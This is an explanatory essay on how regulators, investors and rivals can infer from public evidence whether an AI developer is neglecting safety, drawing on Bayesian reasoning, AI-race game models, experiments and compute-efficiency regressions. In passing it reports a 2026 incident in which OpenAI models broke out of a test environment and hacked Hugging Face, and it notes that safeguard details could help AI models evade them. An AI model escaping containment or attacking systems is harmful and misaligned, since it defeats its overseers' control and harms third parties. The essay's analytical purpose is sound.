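# Inferring from outside whether an AI developer is neglecting safety

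## What counts as neglecting safety, and why outsiders must infer it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train general-purpose AI systems that could do serious harm through malfunction or misuse. Each developer largely decides for itself how much work to put into preventing that harm, and little of this work is visible from outside. Regulators, customers and rivals therefore infer the amount from how fast a developer's systems improve, what it publishes, what its employees say in public and what goes wrong.

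In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July in which its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI disputes the allegations. Bonta is using a visible event to infer something outsiders can't see, the, company's culture. Whether that inference is sound depends first on what "neglect" means.

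Safety effort is the staff, computing power, money and time a developer devotes to finding and reducing the harm its systems could do. Safety neglect is safety effort well below what the developer's own commitments or a stated outside standard require, whether or not harm follows. An outsider has only public information, while an insider, such as an employee or an evaluator with privileged access, also has private information.

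Whether a developer counts as neglecting safety can depend on the standard used to judge it. A developer's own commitments are mainly in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The developer can rewrite that policy. In February 2026 Anthropic removed an earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures were not in place, a change that critics cite in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. An observer could therefore find neglect under the old policy but not under the new one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a person who pushed for the change, says the policy had always left room for such revisions but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

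Outside standards are harder for a developer to change. Few existed when *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described AI-specific regulation as scarce. Since then, California has passed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU has issued a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI has published a governance framework to show how its practices align with both.

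### Effort, effectiveness and outcome

Askell and colleagues use a different test from the one above. They count a system as responsibly developed if its risks are at levels most people would tolerate, given their severity, and the evidence behind the risk estimates is also acceptable. This test is about results, so a developer can work hard and still fail it, or do very little without any harm resulting.

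The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* illustrates the second case. OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI had run evaluations to find this out. But a developer with similar models that had skipped both the evaluations and the safeguards would have had the same clean record in those areas, because the models were too weak to cause severe harm.

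Effort can also fail to work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives this a simple mathematical form. In his model a firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data (the effort), a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost that training errors cause, and β measures how readily more data removes those errors. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error term. If β is 0.1, the same fourfold effort trims it by only 13 percent. Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, so it says nothing about catastrophes, but it does show why a budget is a poor measure of protection.

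The same distinction matters in the Hugging Face case. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that the tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. Seeing an escape and carrying on, or never staffing the monitoring properly, is much closer to neglect than watching the logs and missing the escape, which is an effort that failed. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had moved 25 percent of its production engineers to security work around August. That is a large effort, but the figure doesn't measure how much risk the extra work removes.

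Finally, a developer can take real care and still have a bad outcome. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain filters, access controls and adversarial testing against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but warns that it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. If an attacker found a new way past the filters, people might be hurt even though Anthropic had done everything it promised.

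### What outsiders lack, and who wants to know

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many leading developers invest substantially in safety and security, but that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

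Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. It protects intellectual property and security, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that disclosing details of internal safeguards could help attackers, or the AI models themselves, evade them.

Outsiders have different reasons for wanting to know whether a developer is neglecting safety. A regulator or prosecutor would use the answer to decide whom to investigate and what to demand. Customers could pay less for a neglectful developer's product, or keep it out of hospitals and banks. Neglect exposes investors to the risk of lawsuits and accidents, which the share price ought to reflect. Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, one day after the release of a public statement that the company was "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in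 *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories; their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

Journalists want to know which staff complaints are worth pursuing, since these complaints often become public only through their reporting. In November 2026, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new internal models were too powerful to use safely (relayed in The New Voice of Ukraine, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, 2026). AI risk researchers need to judge how far they can rely on a developer's published test results.

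Rival developers perhaps have the most direct use for knowing whether a developer is neglecting safety, because it affects how careful they can be without falling behind. But they are outsiders too. When asked about Anthropic's safety practices, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, according to TheWrap, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing."

### Why markets, liability and regulation do not settle the matter

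In most industries, nobody needs to estimate a manufacturer's safety budget, because buyers, courts and regulators penalise unsafe products. Askell and colleagues argue that all three work poorly for AI, in large part because they lack information.

Market pressure works when buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones, either before they buy or by watching what goes wrong, because they can then refuse the unsafe product or pay less for it. Buyers can't inspect the safety of an AI system, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software, and even experts struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Waiting for failures to show which systems are unsafe is a bad plan if some failures are irreversible. The developer may not know whether its system is safe either, and if it wrongly believes that it is, it will spend too little on safety without meaning to.

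Even with better information, a developer may spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, and everyone can foresee how safety spending lowers the cost of accidents. The supplier may still invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole, because it recovers only part of the benefit through access fees.

Liability law makes companies pay for harm after it happens, which should give them a reason to prevent it. But many of the people AI systems harm are third parties. A biased tool for assessing defendants harms the defendants, not the court that bought it. Diffuse harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, is hard to trace to one company. A catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, and because a company can't lose more than it owns, it may give too little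 weight to the worst cases.

Plaintiffs are now testing how far existing law reaches. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the suit as a bid to block the companies' development of AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general California statute about business practices, which Bonta's suit also invokes.

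Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. But if they cannot tell how risky a system is, they may be too strict or too lax, and Askell and colleagues add that companies can move abroad and technology can change faster than the rules. The statutes and codes adopted since 2019 supply standards that Askell and colleagues said were missing. They do less to close the information gap, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists as a separate obstacle for policymakers, one that would remain even if the science of AI risk were complete.

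The argument so far treats companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues don't believe this, but they assume it as a worst case. They warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true.

### The cost of a wrong answer

An outsider who wrongly trusts a neglectful developer leaves the public exposed, and rewards the developer for a reputation it has not earned. The cost of a false accusation is less obvious. Askell and colleagues trace it through a game between two developers, each of which either keeps up an acceptable level of safety investment or lets it slip. Let p be the probability that one developer assigns to its rival's staying careful. Staying careful itself is then the better choice if

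p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here a is the developer's payoff when both are careful, b when only it is careful, c when only it cuts back, and d when both cut back. Suppose these are 10, 0, 8 and 4. If the developer thinks its rival is careful with probability p = 0.75, its expected payoff is 7.5 from being careful and 7 from cutting back, so it stays careful. If a false accusation against the rival then lowers p to 0.6, the expected payoffs become 6 and 6.4, and the developer cuts back. The rival, which had done nothing wrong, now has good reason to trust the developer less, so each side's distrust increases the other's.

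The result depends on the payoffs. If a developer does better by cutting back on safety whatever its rival does, trust makes no difference. Models of AI races cover this case in detail. Developers also interact repeatedly, which makes restraint easier to sustain, and a little forgiveness can keep one misreading from leading both sides to cut back. The argument is theoretical, and all three of its authors worked at the time for OpenAI, which has an interest in being trusted.

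Still, the two best-known safety frameworks contain clauses that work much as the game predicts. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every developer with highly capable models can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to match its competitors' risk reduction and to delay development until it can. Unfounded doubt about a single competitor could therefore stop this commitment from taking effect. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition is met, and says it may hold back in other circumstances too. OpenAI, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall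 risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Confirming the change in risk matters most here, because it is meant to stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards over a rumour about a rival.

### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

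The prior odds are the odds of neglect before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the developer neglects safety, divided by its probability if the developer does not.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer neglects safety, and the developer then releases a model without publishing any safety test results. Suppose also that 60 percent of neglectful developers would do this, compared with 20 percent of other developers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Of 100 such developers, 20 would be neglectful, and 12 of those would publish no results. Of the other 80, 16 would publish none. So 12 of the 28 developers that published no results, or about 43 percent, would be neglectful. The evidence more than doubles the probability of neglect, but neglect is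 still the less likely explanation.

An observer who started at even odds would have ended at 3 to 1. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common neglect is among AI developers, so reasonable people will start from different odds. They can still discuss the likelihood ratio, and much of the useful argument is about that ratio.

Acting on a suspicion of neglect makes sense when the posterior odds of neglect exceed the harm of a false accusation divided by the harm of missing real neglect. If missing neglect is four times as bad as a false accusation, odds above 1 to 4 are enough. A researcher can ask for more data early because being wrong risks little, but a public accusation needs stronger evidence.

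Evidence that is equally probable whether a developer is careful or neglectful has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. If 95 percent of careful developers and 95 percent of neglectful ones announce that they take safety seriously, the announcement leaves odds of 1 to 4 unchanged. The absence of disasters is also uninformative when a developer's models are too weak to cause them. An unsupported accusation from a competitor is almost as uninformative, because a rival gains from the claim whether it is true or false. International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports one such accusation, made in September 2026 by Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, who claimed that safety warnings were covering up negligence. Any facts he can produce should be weighed separately.

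Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent. The Axios report on worried staff and the Ukrainian article that relayed it count as one piece of evidence, no matter how many other outlets repeat the report.

The rule also clarifies the dispute in California. Bonta's claim that the attack was predictable, given OpenAI's culture, concerns only how probable such an incident is under neglect. OpenAI replied, in a statement that CBS News printed, that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. In effect, OpenAI is claiming that careful developers have such incidents too, which concerns the other half of the ratio. But its reply supports that conclusion only if some of those laboratories are careful, because the incidents would be just as widespread if all of them neglected safety. A better comparison would be the incident record of a developer whose care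 an independent examiner had confirmed from the inside.

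## When cutting safety work makes a developer faster

Fast progress is evidence of neglect only if neglect makes developers faster. If careful and neglectful developers advanced at the same rate, speed would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Most researchers who model AI races assume that cutting safety work speeds up development, and then work out which developers would cut it. Their results can help an observer set the prior odds that a developer in a particular competitive position is neglecting safety.

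### A race that rewards cutting corners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race as a game of W development rounds. In each round, players either follow safety precautions or ignore them. A safe player loses c from its payoff each round and moves at speed 1, so it needs all W rounds to finish. An unsafe player avoids that loss and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Players share a small benefit b each round, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize B.

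A player that ignores precautions runs two risks. The first is a disaster that wipes out its winnings, which has probability p_r if the player always ignores precautions and half that if it ignores them half the time. The second is being found out by others, which has probability p_fo in each unsafe round and means the player loses that round's income.

When the prize dwarfs the income from each round, a little algebra shows when cutting corners pays. Two safe players finish together and split the prize, which works out at B/2W per round. Two unsafe players also split it, but they finish s times sooner and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p_r, so they average (1 − p_r)·s·B/2W. Both are better off being safe if

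p_r > 1 − 1/s

The individual incentive is different, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety is the better choice only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would gain if everyone were careful. But players in this evolutionary game tend to copy whoever is doing better, and unsafe play takes over in Han and colleagues' simulations.

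By the same formulas, if s is only 1.05, the two thresholds become 5 and 68 percent. A speed gain of 5 percent, which an outsider would struggle to notice, is therefore still enough to make neglect attractive over a wide range of risks, because the winner takes everything however narrow the win.

With s = 1.5 and a 60 percent risk of disaster, unsafe players dominate short races, while safe players do better in very long ones, where steady income matters more than a distant prize. An observer could therefore reasonably start with higher odds of neglect for a developer that believes a decisive breakthrough is close. However, the players in this game care only about their own payoffs, and a real developer with that belief might become more cautious.

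### Getting caught, and standing out

The chance of exposure builds up over a race. As an illustration, take W = 12, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.1. The unsafe player finishes in eight rounds, and the probability that others find it out at least once is

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57

About 43 percent of unsafe players would finish with a clean record. If safe players always have one, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 0.43, and an observer who started at odds of 1 to 4 that a player is unsafe should move to roughly 1 to 9. Finishing early lowers an unsafe player's chance of exposure to about 57 percent, from 72 percent if it took all twelve rounds.

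Exposure does little to deter anyone in this model. With the parameter values Han and colleagues use, an unsafe player facing a safe rival earns 2.4 per round and the prize is worth 10,000, so losing a round's income hardly matters. This is why p_fo appears in neither threshold. A real developer might also lose customers, staff or a lawsuit, which would make neglect less attractive than the model suggests.

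An observer of this race could identify the unsafe player from speed alone, without a leak. The players are otherwise equal and safe ones move at speed 1, so anyone faster is skipping safety work. Real developers, however, differ in compute, staff and data, and a careful developer that could do 50 percent more work would also move at speed 1.5.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models players who race only against their neighbours in a network, where some have far more neighbours than others. Very unequal networks reduced unsafe play under almost all conditions, while a regular grid made almost no difference. Prior odds of unsafe play taken from a model with equally connected players may therefore be too high for an industry with a few central companies. Speed is no easier to interpret, though, because every unsafe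 player in these networks still moves at the same s.

### People and language models in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and in every round chose either Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this rose with each unsafe choice, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

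The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, compared with 64 percent of the time in a group the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10 percent.

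Recent events in the race predicted participants' choices better. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. When both had just played Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds by about 34 percent. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 65 percent of the time after an opponent's unsafe move, and 57 percent of the time when one step behind.

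The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from an exploratory analysis, is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is no longer significant without each participant's first move (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimate reverses, and being further ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. The rules may also have encouraged participants who were behind to play Unsafe, because only winners could lose their earnings and those who expected to lose risked little.

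A follow-up paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's two models 22 and 33 percent, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. These figures describe how the models play a game and aren't evidence about their developers' safety efforts.

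Position in the race had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when last, much like the people who fell behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and the model played Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Position made hardly any difference for GPT-5.4-nano, another OpenAI model.

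It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time.

Pham and colleagues think the reversal in GPT-5-nano's behaviour probably reflects selection. Unsafe moves cover more ground, so the players in front tend to be those that were already making them often. Similarly, among people, winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

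A developer that is behind may neglect safety to catch up, and that neglect may put it ahead. An observer who looks only at the current ranking could therefore find grounds to suspect any developer on it. The prior probability of neglect should depend on where a developer stood before it sped up.

Even at face value, the experimental effect is modest. If an observer starts with a 20 percent chance that a developer is neglecting safety (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 1.34 because the developer has fallen a step behind raises that chance to 25 percent. Choosing between two buttons with £2 at stake is also very different from making a company's decisions about its safety staff.

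### Which developers have most reason to cut corners

Formal models of races are more detailed, but they differ on which developers to suspect. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a capability x and lets it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, varies between scenarios, from 0 if they don't mind a rival winning to 1 if they think it as bad as a disaster.

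Suppose each of n teams knows its own capability and nobody else's. Its best safety level is then

x / (e(n − 1) + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a team with 0.9 chooses 0.45. The weaker the team, the more it cuts.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and equals Δ/e, again up to 1. With e = 1, a leader at 1.6 with a rival at 1.5 now drops to a safety level of 0.1, because giving up more than its lead could put it behind. A leader at 0.9 with a rival at 0.1 has a safety level of 0.8, so the more capable leader is now the more dangerous one.

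An observer's initial suspicions should depend on how much developers know about one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues' work implies that an observer should suspect weak developers if capabilities are secret, and closely matched leaders if they are public. In practice, capabilities are partly public, since developers can test each other's released models but not internal ones.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, which concerns two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, the probability that state 1 wins is

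e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, k1 and k2 are the two states' scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m = 1 and 99 percent of the time if m = 50. Greater decisiveness usually means less safety, because a small lead then adds more to a state's chance of winning.

The effect of making capabilities public depends on how much luck decides the race. Some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead determines who wins. Armstrong and colleagues, who treat every race as perfectly decisive, find that public information is more dangerous than secrecy when enmity is at its maximum,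 though it can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than capability. Public rankings therefore give an observer reason to raise the prior probability of neglect for developers that are close together and lower it for those that are far apart. How much to raise it depends on how decisive the race is.

A developer that is far behind is the hardest case. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weak teams cut safety the most when capabilities are secret. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe of states deploying risky technologies, gives nearly the opposite result. A laggard that isn't very capable holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard is dangerous only if it is close enough to win by gambling and the rivals are highly adversarial. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues'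 model, by contrast, close races are the most dangerous when capabilities are public.

These results conflict partly because the weak teams in the secret version don't know how far behind they are. A developer that knows it is too far behind to catch up by cutting corners has less reason to cut them. This doesn't support a precise rule, but the prior probability of neglecting safety should be higher for a developer within reach of the lead than for one that knows it is hopelessly behind.

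Enmity has a more consistent effect. In all three models, more of it never makes a race safer. A developer can have high enmity in this sense without malice, simply because it expects its rivals to build AI recklessly. A developer's sincere belief that a competitor's victory would be a catastrophe is therefore a reason to raise the prior that it is neglecting safety, even when the belief comes from concern about safety. The belief can also give the developer an excuse to do less safety work.

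### More rivals and more money

Extra rivals make each team less careful in most versions of these models. With secret capabilities and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers each team's safety level from x/2 to x/5. But the overall risk of disaster can fall if capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be very capable, and more capable teams cut fewer corners.

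*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It concludes, less hopefully, that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

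Experiments with language models don't provide a clear test of this. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, but adding players also changed the payoffs.

Whichever account is right, a crowded field may justify higher prior odds that each developer in it is neglecting safety, but it gives no reason to suspect one developer more than another.

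Resources do vary between developers, but it is harder to tell whether they raise or lower risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, so a developer can be fast without neglecting safety. The effect on the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives reverses at a critical market size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. An observer therefore learns little from a developer's wealth without knowing which side of the critical size the market is on.

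By contrast, if money buys capability, the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which capabilities are secret suggests a lower prior that a rich developer is neglecting safety. The version in which capabilities are public suggests a lower prior only if the money has bought a comfortable lead.

None of these models gives the odds that a developer is neglecting safety. They predict how much safety effort a developer will choose, but don't define how little effort counts as neglect. They can help an observer rank developers by how tempted they are to cut safety work, but the observer still has to judge how large the differences are.

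### Does leaving out safety work save time?

These results all depend on the assumption that cutting safety work makes a developer faster, which none of these researchers tests. Han and colleagues justify the higher speed of unsafe players on the grounds that precautions and ethical approvals take time and effort, but they don't measure how much. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. The human participants moved 1.5 steps because the rules set that distance. Several models in which neglect is advantageous are therefore not several independent pieces of evidence that it is advantageous in practice.

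A simple calculation shows how strong the assumption can be. If a developer spends a fraction f of its development time on safety work, and nothing else changes, then dropping all of that work multiplies its speed by at most

1 / (1 − f)

A speed of 1.5 requires f to be one third. If safety work takes up 10 percent of the schedule, dropping it makes the developer at most 11 percent faster. The speedup depends on safety work's share of the schedule, which can differ greatly from its share of staff or budget. A few testers can hold up a release for weeks, while a large research team working alongside the developers may not delay it at all.

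The true gain could be even smaller, because some safety work improves the product. Training a model to make fewer harmful errors also makes it more useful to paying customers. In Tsoy's model, a firm that skimps on safety data ends up with a more expensive product. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of Stafford and colleagues' model treats safety and research progress as complements, meaning that investing in one makes investing in the other more worthwhile.

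Suppose that safety work takes 10 percent of a developer's schedule and half of that work also catches faults that would hurt the product. If the developer drops all the safety work and repairing the missed faults takes 5 percent of the original schedule, the developer finishes about 5 percent sooner. If the repairs take 12 percent, the developer finishes later than if it had kept the safety work.

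A developer may also have to make repairs long after it saved time by cutting safety work. OpenAI moved engineers to security work around August, the month after the Hugging Face attack. If the move was a response to the attack, and if the attack resulted from neglect, which OpenAI disputes, then OpenAI spent some of the time it had saved earlier on repairs. An observer who measured its progress in the spring would have seen only the time saved.

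Safety work can lead to faster deployment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes risk compensation, in which making a technology safer encourages competitors to deploy riskier versions of it than they otherwise would. A developer that had just improved its safeguards might therefore release a powerful model sooner, and an outsider could mistake the early release for a sign of neglect.

The assumption that cutting safety work makes a developer faster is most plausible for work that must finish before the developer can take its next step, such as a dangerous-capability test before release or a pause in training while engineers fix a security flaw. Skipping these saves days or weeks. The assumption is much less plausible for monitoring. A developer that leaves its AI agents' logs unread saves the cost c in Han and colleagues' game, but it may gain no speed, and it can keep the money as profit.

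## Comparing a developer's progress with its resources

If skipping safety work makes a developer faster, its models should be better than expected given its resources. An observer can look for this by estimating the developer's unexplained progress, the part of its performance not accounted for by compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model), release date and other known inputs. This requires choosing a measure of capability, estimating how much compute each model took to train, and subtracting the progress made by the whole industry.

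Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, followed these steps for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether leading developers succeed through proprietary techniques or simply through more compute. They weren't looking for neglect, but their calculation also shows how easily another kind of advantage, such as one gained by cutting safety work, could go unnoticed in the data.

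### Choosing a measure of capability

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected them for lucky guesses. They then converted each score y, a number between 0 and 1, into log-odds:

Y = ln(y / (1 − y))

Converting test scores to log-odds accounts for the 100 percent ceiling. Doubling the odds of a correct answer raises a score of 50 percent to 67 percent but a score of 90 percent only to about 95 percent, though the two improvements are equal in log-odds.

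Any single test eventually becomes too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 tests into one scale. Epoch estimates how hard each test is by comparing models that have taken several of them, and models that do well on harder tests score higher. The units are arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

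Epoch intends a 10-point jump to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This matters more for measuring how fast a developer is improving than for determining which developer is ahead.

The choice of measure can also determine which developer looks suspiciously good. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, September 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Someone who already distrusted either company could find a measure on which it was ahead, so an observer should choose a measure before looking at the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers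 can optimise their models for particular tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

### Estimating compute

Mertens and colleagues estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

c = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, which is close to the figure the researchers use for Meta's Llama 2 70B.

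For open models, whose parameters anyone can download, the researchers took N from a public leaderboard and collected D by hand from developers' pages and papers. For large closed models, they could find only estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, and they describe these estimates as very uncertain. They repeated their analysis without those models and still found that compute was the main source of progress among the most capable models of the time. But an observer who suspects OpenAI or Anthropic of neglecting safety can't leave out those companies' models.

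Any error in the observer's estimate of a developer's compute carries over in full to the estimate of its unexplained progress. If a developer used twice as much compute as the observer thinks, its model will look twice as efficient as it is. To detect an efficiency gain of 25 percent, the observer therefore needs a compute estimate with an error well below 25 percent.

The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use a lot of it. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on this compute. Epoch AI, for simplicity, treats every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. An observer who applies the study's results to today's leading models has to assume that they vary in similar ways to the models in the study.

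### Removing the industry trend

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result when all of them vary at once. The regression of Mertens and colleagues is

Y_i = β0 + βc·log(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Y_i is model i's score in log-odds, and β0 is a constant. βc·log(c_i) is the contribution of training compute, with logarithms to base 10. δ_t is the contribution of the model's release period, and represents techniques that spread through the whole industry. ν_j is the contribution of developer j, relative to a group of small developers. ε_i is the part of model i's score that the other terms don't explain.

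The estimate of βc is 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by that amount, which would take a model from 50 percent to 69 percent.

The researchers convert the other terms into compute as well. An effect of size δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(δ / βc)

For models released between July 2024 and March 2025, the period effect is 0.692 relative to models released up to September 2023. This gives M = 7.5, meaning that a developer in the earlier period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. An observer who ignored this would find unexplained progress at almost every developer, because later models benefit from shared discoveries.

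The estimate of shared progress varies by period and model size. According to the coefficients, all of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second of the study's three periods. The researchers also ran the regression separately on the larger and smaller halves of the major developers' models. By the formula above, the results imply a shared gain of about 51-fold for the larger models and less than twofold for the smaller ones. An observer who applied the 7.5-fold figure to large models could therefore mistake some of the industry's progress for unusual efficiency by a developer whose models came out late.

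### What is left over

The part of a developer's progress that compute and release period don't explain is ν_j + ε_i. But neglect could affect any term in the equation except the constant. If a developer moves computers from safety research to a larger training run, the gain appears in the compute term and counts as explained. If it has always neglected safety, the gain is part of ν_j, together with everything else that makes the developer good at its work. If it began to neglect safety halfway through the study, some of the gain is in the ε_i of its later models. If every developer neglects safety equally, the gain is in δ_t, so no developer stands out.

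Developer effects account for 14 percent of the differences in performance across all 809 models. The efficiency advantage over the small developers ranges from 2.3-fold for China's DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Microsoft and Nvidia. These advantages are found mainly among smaller models, where some companies consistently get good results from little compute. If high efficiency were a reliable sign of neglecting safety, suspicion would fall mostly on the makers of these small models rather than on the developers with the most capable ones.

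The estimates are much less certain for the developers that attract the most suspicion. The coefficients imply a roughly tenfold advantage for OpenAI and a roughly ninefold advantage for Anthropic, but neither is statistically distinguishable from no advantage.

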